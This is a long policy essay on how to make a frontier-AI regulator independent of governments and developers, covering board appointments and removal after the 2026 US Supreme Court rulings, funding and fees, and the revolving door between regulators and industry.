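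*Building Independent and Accountable Regulators*, an article by OECD analysts in The Regulatory Review, reports that a majority of independent regulators publish draft decisions for comment and respond to the comments. Only 54 per cent publish information on whether they meet their own legal obligations. An AI board could publish its reasoning and votes but withhold test details that would help someone build a weapon. It should give those details to a small committee of legislators with security clearance, so that someone outside the agency can check whether the secrecy is justified.

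**Committee hearings.** Legislators can question the chair in public about past decisions and general policy. If they ask about a pending licence, the hearing becomes another way to pressure the regulator, so an AI statute should keep pending cases out of hearings. The committee also needs staff who can tell a good technical answer from an evasive one.

In a judicial review, a court can check whether the board stayed within its powers, heard both sides and had evidence for its conclusion, but it will not usually repeat the technical judgement. Developers have the money and the motive to challenge a refusal, while an unsafe approval may have no obvious victim until something goes wrong. If only developers can sue, the board will learn that only refusals carry a legal risk. Letting consumer or safety groups challenge approvals would correct some of that imbalance, though it would also delay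 safe models.

Ministers have legitimate knowledge that a board lacks, especially about national security, and they need a proper way to pass it on. According to The Regulatory Review, 59 per cent of regulators can receive government guidance on long-term strategy and 23 per cent on individual decisions. Guidance on strategy is much easier to defend. A direction to an AI board should be in writing, apply to every developer and be published with the board's reply before the cases it affects. A minister who has secret intelligence about one company can submit it as evidence, and the cleared committee should be told of the submission.

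Directions only work if private contact is prohibited. FERC has long restricted outside communications about pending cases. After *Slaughter*, Mark Christie, a former FERC chair, warned that lobbyists might "start lobbying the administration" to get the result they wanted, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence*. Laura Swett, the current chair, replied that the ruling did not affect the restrictions, which rest on the right to a fair procedure. She may well be right about the law, but a commissioner who can be fired at any time will find it harder to refuse private contact.

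A government may need to overrule the board in an emergency, such as a war. Britain has had a model for this since 1998, when Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates but let the Treasury take it back if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. The Treasury appears never to have used the power.

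The same time limits would suit an order to halt an AI model, because the developer can switch the model back on when the order lapses. They would not work for an order to release one, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), people can copy them within hours and legislators cannot later recall the copies. An AI statute could let ministers override the board on their own to stop a model, but require the legislature to vote before any release that cannot be undone.

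## Appointing, protecting and removing board members

A government that cannot overrule a board can still replace its members, either slowly, by filling seats as terms end, or quickly, by dismissing members or persuading them to leave. How much influence it gains either way depends on statutory details that legislators can easily overlook, such as whether a replacement gets a full term.

### Filling a vacancy

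A minister or president usually nominates someone for an empty seat, and in some countries the legislature then questions the nominee or votes on the appointment. Before the nomination, an independent panel can advertise the post, interview applicants and send the minister a shortlist.

According to the OECD, independent panels help nominate the leaders of 46 per cent of established economic regulators in energy, communications, transport and water, sometimes alongside a minister. In communications, governments nominate the leaders of 59 per cent of regulators without a panel, the highest share of the four sectors.

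A panel does not always limit the minister much. A minister who picks the panel's members can influence the shortlist, and a long shortlist will probably include the minister's favourite. In Britain, the panel tells ministers which candidates are fit for the post, but ministers may still appoint someone the panel rejected if they justify the choice publicly.

For an AI regulator, a shortlist of two or three names would leave the minister a real choice without making the selection panel pointless. Nobody who works for an AI developer should sit on the panel. The panel should also be able to approach candidates itself, since people with well-paid jobs may not answer a government advertisement.

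Legislatures' power over appointments also varies. British parliamentary committees question candidates for some senior posts, but ministers can ignore the result. In 2016 the Education Committee declined to support Amanda Spielman as England's chief schools inspector, and the education secretary appointed her anyway. The US Senate can reject a nominee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the need for Senate consent can influence whom a president nominates.

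A binding vote on nominees gives the legislature real power but also lets it leave seats empty by not voting. One compromise is for a nominee to take office unless the legislature votes against them within, say, 60 days. Legislators who object then have to say so publicly.

### Why renewable terms invite deference

A board member in the first year of a five-year term has little to gain from pleasing the minister. If the minister decides on reappointment, the member has more reason to do so as the term runs out.

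Suppose a second term would pay a board member $400,000 more than her next best job. She thinks that voting to refuse a licence the minister wants granted would cut her chance of reappointment from 80 to 40 per cent. The vote would cost her $160,000 in expected income (0.4 × $400,000), even though nobody has threatened her. These figures are invented, but the members most exposed to this pressure are probably those whose other jobs would pay much less. An engineer with a standing offer from a developer has less to lose by annoying the minister than an academic or a career official, who may have no better-paid alternative.

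James Madison proposed in 1789 that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a fixed number of years, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He wanted the officer to depend on the Senate, which would have to consent to every reappointment. A legislature that wants to avoid this dependence should make board members' terms long and non-renewable.

A single term forces out good members, and a member who cannot be reappointed may start thinking about a job in the industry, so a single term works best with a cooling-off period. Knowledge of AI also becomes outdated quickly, and someone appointed in 2026 for 14 years would be judging the models of 2040. A single term of seven to ten years seems a reasonable compromise. If a legislature prefers renewable terms, it could let the selection panel decide on renewal.

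Board members who first fill a partial term can still need reappointment. A US Federal Reserve governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed, but one who has finished a predecessor's term can. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 and needed reappointment a year later for a term that runs to 2038, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*.

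### How many seats a government fills

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the board. If a board has seven members on seven-year terms, with one term ending each year, a government that lasts four years fills four seats. It gains a majority only with the fourth appointment, so its predecessors' appointees can outvote its own for most of its time in office.

Resignations and dismissals can speed this up. Three of the seven members have terms that would outlast the government, and the government gains an extra seat to fill each time one of them leaves early. The table assumes that these departures happen in the government's first year.

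| Early departures among those three | Seats the government fills in four years | When its appointees become a majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Fourth year |
| One | 5 | Third year |
| Two | 6 | Second year |
| Three | 7 | First year |

If one of the other four members resigns, the government fills that seat sooner but still fills only four in total. A government can therefore appoint the whole board by dismissing only three well-chosen members and filling the remaining seats as they open through normal turnover.

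Longer terms reduce the number of seats one government fills. With *n* seats and terms of *T* years, a government in office for *g* years fills about *n* × *g* / *T* seats. Terms have to last at least nine years and four months (7 × 4 / 3) to limit a four-year government to three seats out of seven. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, as the Supreme Court noted in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), so a president fills two seats in four years if every governor serves a full term. The NRC has five members on five-year terms, so a president fills four seats in the same period.

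The statute should also require a replacement to serve only the rest of the departed member's term. Suppose the three long-serving members all resign in the first year and their replacements get full seven-year terms. Those three terms would end at the same time as that of the member appointed normally that year, so a later government could fill four seats, a majority, at once.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

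Terms of office slow a government down only if it cannot dismiss members at will. For 90 years, American regulators relied on a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, for protection against such dismissals. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the FTC for political reasons, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

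Humphrey was a poor example of an expert regulator. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* describes him as a Republican loyalist who got the job after losing a Senate race. He also had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. For-cause protection covers members captured by industry as well as independent ones, because voting with the industry is not misconduct.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the constitutional text, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president needs officers to carry out the laws on his behalf, and cannot fairly answer for what they do if he cannot remove them. Roberts added that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it debated removing officers in the new departments.

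The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues them in court. Roberts classed all of these as executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He also argued that shielding agencies from the president does not free them from politics, because it makes them more subservient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution leaves this choice to Congress and the president, who had made it together for over a century. Presidents could already influence the FTC in other ways, by naming its chair, putting pressure on its budget and dismissing a commissioner who neglected the job.

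Her most useful point for board designers is that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal at will. Without it, a president can cut short any fixed term, empty the seats meant for the other party, and even leave a commission with only its chair. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had already shrunk to one member by late August 2025, after Trump dismissed its three Democrats and one of its two Republicans resigned.

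Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of this worry. Congress gave these agencies broad power to make rules and judge cases when it thought the president could not control them, and now he can. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so it might need two-thirds of both houses to withdraw powers it granted by simple majority.

### What the ruling covers

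The Court ruled only on the FTC, but most lawyers expect the decision to apply well beyond that agency. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and FERC among the agencies whose members the president can now dismiss without cause. It also notes that he can have their staff removed by telling an agency's head to fire a subordinate or be fired.

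The law governing FERC contains the same removal clause as the FTC's, according to Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency*. Eleven former FERC commissioners had warned the Court that at-will removal could make the agency partisan. They argued that the agency's structure had let members of both parties agree on the basis of engineering and economics. FERC had started to follow the administration's lead even before the ruling. In October 2025, it began work at the energy secretary's direction on rules for connecting very large electricity users to the grid.

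A federal licensing body for frontier AI would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*, because it would make rules, decide applications and punish violations. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress might not, because Roberts contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies that may lose their independence, so even a testing body might not be protected. Some proposals assume that the president could not remove members of a private board, which is a separate legal question.

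### Why Lisa Cook kept her seat

On the same day, the Court let Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, after the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board, an accusation she denies. A district court ordered that she stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and the justices voted five to four to leave that order in place.

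The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that only the president could judge whether he had "cause" to dismiss a governor. It held that courts can review the president's reason, which must pass a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The test is whether the accusation shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants someone "more congenial". Otherwise any past mistake would become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would vote with that in mind.

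The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook met this standard. She won because Trump had skipped the procedure. Before dismissing her, he had to explain the evidence, give her a way to respond and set a deadline. He did not have to hold anything like a trial, and an exchange of documents might be enough.

The Court relied on history to explain why the Federal Reserve differs from the FTC. The first Congress created a national bank outside the president's control, a second bank followed in 1816, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Sotomayor, who voted for Cook, asked in *Slaughter* why only monetary policy deserved this treatment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with Roberts in *Slaughter* but against Cook, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal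 Reserve Governors* (2026). The report suggests that other agencies may now have to find a parallel from the founding era, which would be difficult for an AI regulator.

After Cook's victory, the White House told her in August 2026 that the president was again considering her dismissal. On 7 October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, made up of his economic adviser Kevin Hassett and two other administration officials. The Straits Times reported that it planned a closed four-hour hearing for 5 November. Trump said that he had to be able to fire people who "cannot be trusted to tell the truth".

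Cook's lawyer complained that Hassett had already made up his mind. Cook would also have to hand over her documents immediately but would see the White House's only seven days before the hearing, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. The committee moved the hearing to 14 December, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Her lawyers announced on 17 November that she would not attend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Officials had already warned that the committee might hold her absence against her.

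A right to a hearing protects a board member much less if the person who wants to dismiss them chooses the panel. Courts can still review the outcome, and in this case they probably will.

### What remains open to Congress

The table lists the main tools that Congress still has for agencies covered by *Slaughter*, with the obvious way around each.

| Tool | Position after *Slaughter* | How a president could get around it |
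|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Still usable as a limit on how long members serve | Dismiss them earlier |
| Qualifications, such as technical experience | The Court did not rule on them | Leave the seat empty |
| Limits on seats per party | Open to challenge | Dismiss the other party's members and appoint nobody |
| Senate consent | Required by the Constitution for the heads of agencies | Work with the members already in office |
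| Quorum and supermajority rules | Probably allowed | Accept that the agency cannot act |
| Court review of the agency's decisions | Unaffected | Count on nobody suing |

The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority vote so that the majority needs the support of at least one member from the other party. The rule would have to count all seats, including empty ones. If a five-member commission needs four votes, a president who dismisses both opposition members leaves it unable to decide anything. If it needs only two-thirds of the members present, the remaining three can still make decisions on their own.

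Court review may be the most durable of these protections. A president can dismiss a commissioner who refuses to license a model, but the replacement still has to give reasons that the evidence supports. Court review helps only if the statute requires a public record and lets someone other than the developer sue.

### The European Court and Hungary

European Union law reaches nearly the opposite result for data protection authorities. Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years. On 1 January 2012, the government replaced his office with a new authority, ending his term almost three years early, and gave the new post to someone else. The government argued that a country may reorganise its own institutions.

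In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) that Hungary had broken EU law, which required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". The judges accepted that Hungary could change its authority, but held that it had to let Jóri finish his term or remove him on the grounds already in its law. They reasoned that if a government could end a term early whenever it reorganised an office, the threat alone might lead the supervisor into "prior compliance" with the government's wishes. The US Supreme Court justices made much the same argument about Cook, but only for the Federal Reserve.

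The ruling closes a loophole in most for-cause clauses, which do not stop a legislature from removing a board member by abolishing the post. An AI statute should state that if the legislature reorganises the board, its members move to the successor body for the rest of their terms. A later legislature could repeal that clause too unless a constitution or treaty protects it, and Hungary lost only because EU law takes precedence over national law.

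Even so, Jóri never returned to the job. The judgment came less than six months before his term would have ended. Humphrey had died by the time the Supreme Court decided his case, and his estate received back pay. Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC commissioner, was out of office for most of the 15 months before she lost her case. Cook is the exception, because a court kept her at work while her case proceeded. The public needs a functioning regulator rather than compensation for its former members, so this interim protection matters more to the public than the final judgment.

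Countries that are free to protect board members should therefore settle four things in the statute:

- the grounds for removal, such as serious misconduct, incapacity, a hidden financial interest or repeated absence, with an express exclusion for votes and policy disagreements
- who finds the facts, preferably a judge or a panel chosen before any dispute arises
- whether the member stays in office until then, with a court able to order a suspension if the accusation is grave
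- what happens to the member if the legislature abolishes or merges the regulator

### A dismissal and a departure in 2025

In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had chaired the agency under President Joe Biden and had four years of his term left. The law listed the same grounds for removing NRC commissioners as for removing FTC commissioners, but the White House cited none of them. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals. Hanson replied that the dismissal was contrary to law and long-standing precedent, an argument that would probably fail after *Slaughter*.

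Three weeks before Hanson's removal, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. After the removal, the remaining commissioners had to judge safety knowing that the president could dismiss them by email. That brings back some of the pressure to promote nuclear power that Congress had tried to remove when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. There are reasonable arguments for faster licensing, and nobody has shown that Hanson's removal changed the decision on any reactor.

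In January 2025 the British government announced that Marcus Bokkerink was stepping down as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, about halfway through a five-year term. He was not formally dismissed, but press reports said that ministers had pushed him out. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business until 2020. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said that Bokkerink had recognised that it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and businesses had complained that the authority was slow and unpredictable on mergers.

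Critics objected to the timing as well as to Gurr's background. The authority had gained new powers over the largest technology companies only three weeks earlier, and Amazon was an obvious candidate for regulation under them. Critics also feared that other regulators would feel pressure to go easier on companies. Supporters could answer that Gurr had left Amazon more than four years before and that someone who has run a large technology business understands the market. A rule barring people who had worked for the industry in the past three years would not have excluded him, unless he still owned shares.

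The authority kept regulating technology companies. In October 2025 it used the new powers to give Google and Apple a special status that lets it impose conduct rules on them. By then the government had also issued the authority a formal "steer" to give more weight to growth and investment. The new chair's effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe which cases the authority would have opened under Bokkerink.

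For-cause protection does little when a chair agrees to resign at a minister's request, because the chair never invokes it. A statute could require ministers to publish any request that a board member resign and the reasons for it. Members would still sometimes leave quietly, but a minister who hid the request would be breaking the law.

### Stopping a board without dismissing anyone

A government can also disable a board by failing to fill its seats. If the seven-member board described above has a quorum of four and the government nominates nobody, the board loses its quorum once four members' terms have ended. If two members with longer terms resigned early, this would happen in the second year.

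A board can also lose its quorum by accident. In January 2017 President Trump replaced Norman Bay as chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) with another commissioner, and Bay resigned. Two of the five seats were already empty, so his departure left FERC one member short of a quorum. It could not approve major gas pipelines or decide contested cases until August. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum for over five years from January 2017, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

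The NRC came close to the same position after Hanson's dismissal. Another commissioner's term expired on 30 June 2025, which left three members, the minimum for a quorum. Until the Senate confirmed him for a new term about four weeks later, any one of the three could have stopped the commission from acting by staying away.

Deciding cases without a quorum is risky too. Starting in 2008, the US National Labor Relations Board decided almost 600 cases with two members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that it had needed three. If an AI regulator did the same, a developer that lost a case could have the decision thrown out years later.

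Whether developers benefit from a board without a quorum depends on what the law lets them do in the meantime. If they need a licence before they release a model, none of them can proceed, and they will press the government to appoint someone quickly. If they may release a model unless the board objects within 90 days, they can release any model once that period ends, because the board cannot object. In the second case, the statute should pause the 90-day period until the board can meet. Any emergency halt ordered by the chief executive should also stay in force until then.

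Many American agencies reduce vacancies by letting members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives. FTC commissioners can stay indefinitely and FERC commissioners for a limited time, while NRC commissioners must leave when their terms end. Letting members stay keeps the board working, but those who do are easy to influence because the government can replace them whenever it finds a nominee. A limit of six months to a year would be sensible.

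Ministers often choose temporary chairs without the usual competition, and a temporary chair who wants the permanent job has an incentive to please the minister who will fill it. The other members could instead elect one of their own to act as chair, much as the FTC's commissioners originally elected theirs.

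## Funding, pay and moves between regulator and industry

Governments and companies can pressure a regulator through its budget and its employees' careers, even if they cannot influence who sits on its board. Board members with secure terms still need money to hire inspectors, and those inspectors may hope to work for the companies they inspect.

### Who can cut the budget

The table compares four common ways to fund a regulator.

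| Source of money | Who decides the amount | Who can punish the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, usually on the government's proposal | The government or the legislature, by cutting next year's budget |
| Multi-year budget | The same people, every three to five years | The same people, but usually only at renewal |
| Fees on regulated firms | The legislature, a ministry or the regulator | A large firm, by leaving, disputing its bill or lobbying for lower fees |
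| Levy on a wider base | Usually the legislature | The legislature, by lowering the rate, but rarely a single payer |

A regulator funded by industry fees can still depend on politicians for its budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress votes each year on how much it may spend.

Guaranteed funding does little for a regulator if the president controls the person who has to request it. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it tried to avoid an annual vote on its funding by letting the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, requested no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the limit by almost half.

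A multi-year budget protects the regulator between renewals, but rising pay can reduce the number of staff it covers. If the cost of hiring AI researchers rose by 15 per cent a year (an invented figure), a flat budget would pay for 43 per cent fewer of them in its fifth year than in its first. A legislature could prevent this by linking the budget to pay in the technology industry.

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A centre that needs a developer to lobby for its budget has a reason not to annoy that developer, even if the developer sincerely wants a competent tester.

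### What happens when one payer leaves

Suppose an AI regulator needs $100 million a year and charges five developers $20 million each. If one stops paying, the regulator loses enough money to employ 80 people at $250,000 each. It could make up the loss by charging the other four $25 million each, but they would object to a 25 per cent increase.

A developer cannot legally refuse to pay a compulsory fee, but it can dispute the bill in court, move its operations abroad, or reorganise so that it no longer meets the legal definition of a frontier developer. Even the possibility of these responses might make the regulator hesitate before a tough decision.

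The regulator could instead raise the same $100 million from 2,000 customers who buy large amounts of computing power, as some proposals for AI licensing bodies suggest. If they all paid the same, each would owe $50,000, and losing one would barely affect the regulator's budget. But a legislature would probably charge customers in proportion to the computing power they buy. If the largest developer bought a fifth of the total, it would again pay $20 million, and its departure would do as much damage as before.

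A levy on many customers reduces the regulator's dependence on developers only if no customer pays a large share. The legislature could cap each customer's share at 2 per cent of the budget, though smaller customers would then pay more towards regulating models they did not build. A reserve fund is simpler. With $40 million in reserve, the regulator could cover the loss of a customer that pays $20 million a year for two years while it went to court or the legislature changed the fees.

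### Drug-review fees

The main precedent for charging companies to have their products reviewed is the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies had complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new drugs, partly because it had too few reviewers. Under the act, companies pay fees, which the FDA uses to hire staff, and the FDA tries to meet agreed deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data is now over $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme.

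A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not lose the fee by refusing an application. But the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which authorizes the fees, expires every five years, and before Congress renews it, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. These negotiations are the system's weakness because they let companies that cannot withhold fees individually bargain collectively over how the agency uses the money.

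GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life. That comparison favours the fees, but it omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

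In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The odds of a safety withdrawal were about five times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Such withdrawals are rare, so a handful of cases can change that estimate a lot. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their main conclusion.

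If the finding is right, it is stronger evidence against tight deadlines than against fees, since a publicly funded agency could also rush its reviews to meet a deadline. But the fees gave companies a say in the deadlines and in how the FDA spent the money. For the first ten years, the law barred the FDA from using the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale.

An AI regulator could charge fees without copying these features. The legislature could put a permanent fee formula in the statute and let the regulator set its own review times and spend the fees on monitoring models after release. A missed deadline should never count as approval.

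### How the next job affects this one

The prospect of a job in industry can make officials lenient, but it can also make them tougher than their colleagues, because they want to show employers how well they know the rules. A company that wants influence over the regulator will value a friendly official, while a law firm that defends clients against the regulator may prefer one who has enforced the rules skilfully.

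deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both predictions on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

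SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher in enforcement than those who left for other firms. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this defence work, rather than the median, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This may be because the best lawyers won more and received better offers, although the results held after attempts to adjust for ability.

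There were also some signs of leniency, with enforcement weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covered cases only after the SEC had filed charges, so it would have missed a lawyer who helped to get a case dropped before then. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

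*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found clearer signs of favouritism among US patent examiners. It linked decisions on over a million patent applications to the examiners who made them and the law firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners could not easily pick the strongest applications from a firm they liked. They still granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

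Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other plausible employers in the same postal area as their future employer, especially in years when firms were hiring. This suggests that examiners were not simply joining firms whose work they already liked. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. The favoured patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21 to 27 per cent less often.

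The findings may differ because the two jobs are different. SEC lawyers build their reputations in public cases, where firms that defend clients against the SEC can see how well they litigate. A junior patent examiner works mostly alone, supervisors often approve the work without much checking, and the law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter.

AI testing has something in common with both. A board's decision to refuse a licence would be public, but few people would know how hard an individual evaluator had tried to break a model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. A tester who gave up after five hours would have reported that the safeguards held. An AI regulator should therefore have a second team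 repeat some tests, and should record how long each team spent on them.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to follow the careers of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators (described in Cochrane 2014). More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense. If banks hired officials as a reward for leniency, one might expect more officials to leave when enforcement was weak. The researchers think officials treat the job as training, and that strict enforcement makes their knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks.

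Their evidence comes from comparisons between states and periods, so a favour that one official did for one bank could easily go undetected. The schooling explanation is not entirely reassuring, since it implies that officials have a reason to make rules complicated. The patent study has the strongest design, and it shows that favouritism can happen where officials have a lot of discretion and little supervision.

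### Rules on later jobs

A cooling-off period makes a favour harder to repay. For a year, for example, SEC rules barred former enforcement chief Robert Khuzami from personally appearing before the agency on behalf of his new law firm's clients. But POGO pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues and their clients behind the scenes. Former SEC staff must also file a disclosure if they represent clients before the agency within two years of leaving.

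A ban on appearances would do even less in AI, where a developer might hire a tester to learn how the regulator tests models. The statute would have to ban working for developers or advising them for pay. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS.

A lifetime ban seems excessive for AI, because inside knowledge of this year's tests will be much less useful in two or three years. It would also most discourage sought-after experts, the people the regulator most needs. A researcher who could earn $2 million a year at a developer and $200,000 at a university would lose $3.6 million under even a two-year ban, whereas someone with no offer from a developer would lose nothing.

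The regulator can make a temporary ban on joining industry easier for departing staff by paying them while it lasts. The AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, who earn up to £145,000 a year, apart from senior leaders. If ten left each year and each received a year's paid leave at that rate, the cost would be £1.45 million a year. Paid leave would not replace a multimillion-dollar salary, but it would let people without savings accept the restriction. They should be free to do university research during the ban, because their skills could go out of date in a year without practice.

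The strictest rules should apply to board members and others who decide cases. Many established regulators already vary their rules by rank. In a 2021 survey of energy, communications, transport and water regulators, reported in the OECD's *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators*, 48 per cent restricted the jobs that senior managers below board level could take after leaving, but only 27 per cent did so for middle and junior staff.

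### Shares and secondments

Nearly half of the regulators in the same survey ban their staff from owning shares in the industry, and the rest allow it under conflict-of-interest rules. A ban can cost staff a lot of money in AI. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the AI Security Institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth over $22 million, ignoring the effect of new shares.

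A legislature can reduce the financial burden of selling shares without letting officials keep them. American federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into broad funds or government bonds. Unvested stock options are harder to deal with. A recruit should give them up before starting, because a developer that can decide whether to honour them still has power over the official.

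Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the regulator for a fixed time, bring in expertise quickly. But a person who expects to return to a developer has more reason to please it than someone who hopes for a job there. In the OECD survey, 44 per cent of regulators exchanged staff with other bodies in their own country, mostly other parts of government, although a few exchanged staff with the industry.

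The US government can borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI while on leave from Georgetown University, told the Washington Examiner that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. Nonprofits can also lend staff, but some of their donors have stakes in AI developers. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to AI policy work, had a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million before he moved it to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

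An AI regulator should pay seconded staff itself, publish who lent them and who funds the lender, and keep them off cases in which the lender or its funders have an interest. It should not borrow evaluators from developers. If it needs a developer's engineer to explain a model, it can question that engineer as a witness.

### Pay and recruitment at the AI institutes

These rules make it harder to hire experts, which many regulators already struggle to do. Only 28 per cent of those in the OECD survey could recruit enough qualified people for all their posts, and shortages were relatively common in computing and data science. Keeping staff is also hard. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of people who started in US bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those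 who started in 2008.

Freedom to set salaries seems to help regulators compete somewhat with industry pay. Of the regulators that have to follow government pay rules, 61 per cent told the OECD that they paid less than their industry, compared with 37 per cent of those that set their own pay. But no plausible pay scale would match what AI companies offer. Many employees of the AI Security Institute turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, and some described the job as a "tour of duty". An institute that relies on short stays, however, will keep losing people just as they become most useful.

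Neither the British nor the American institute appears to publish figures on how many of its staff leave for developers, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, previously worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year, though such moves are not evidence of favours.

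In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but replaced him almost immediately. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported only that the department chose someone else while Burns was still joining. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

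A published rule on past employment might also have excluded Burns, but he would have known before accepting the job, and the rule would have treated former employees of every developer alike. When officials decide case by case which company's former staff are acceptable, they can use conflict-of-interest concerns to favour one developer over another.

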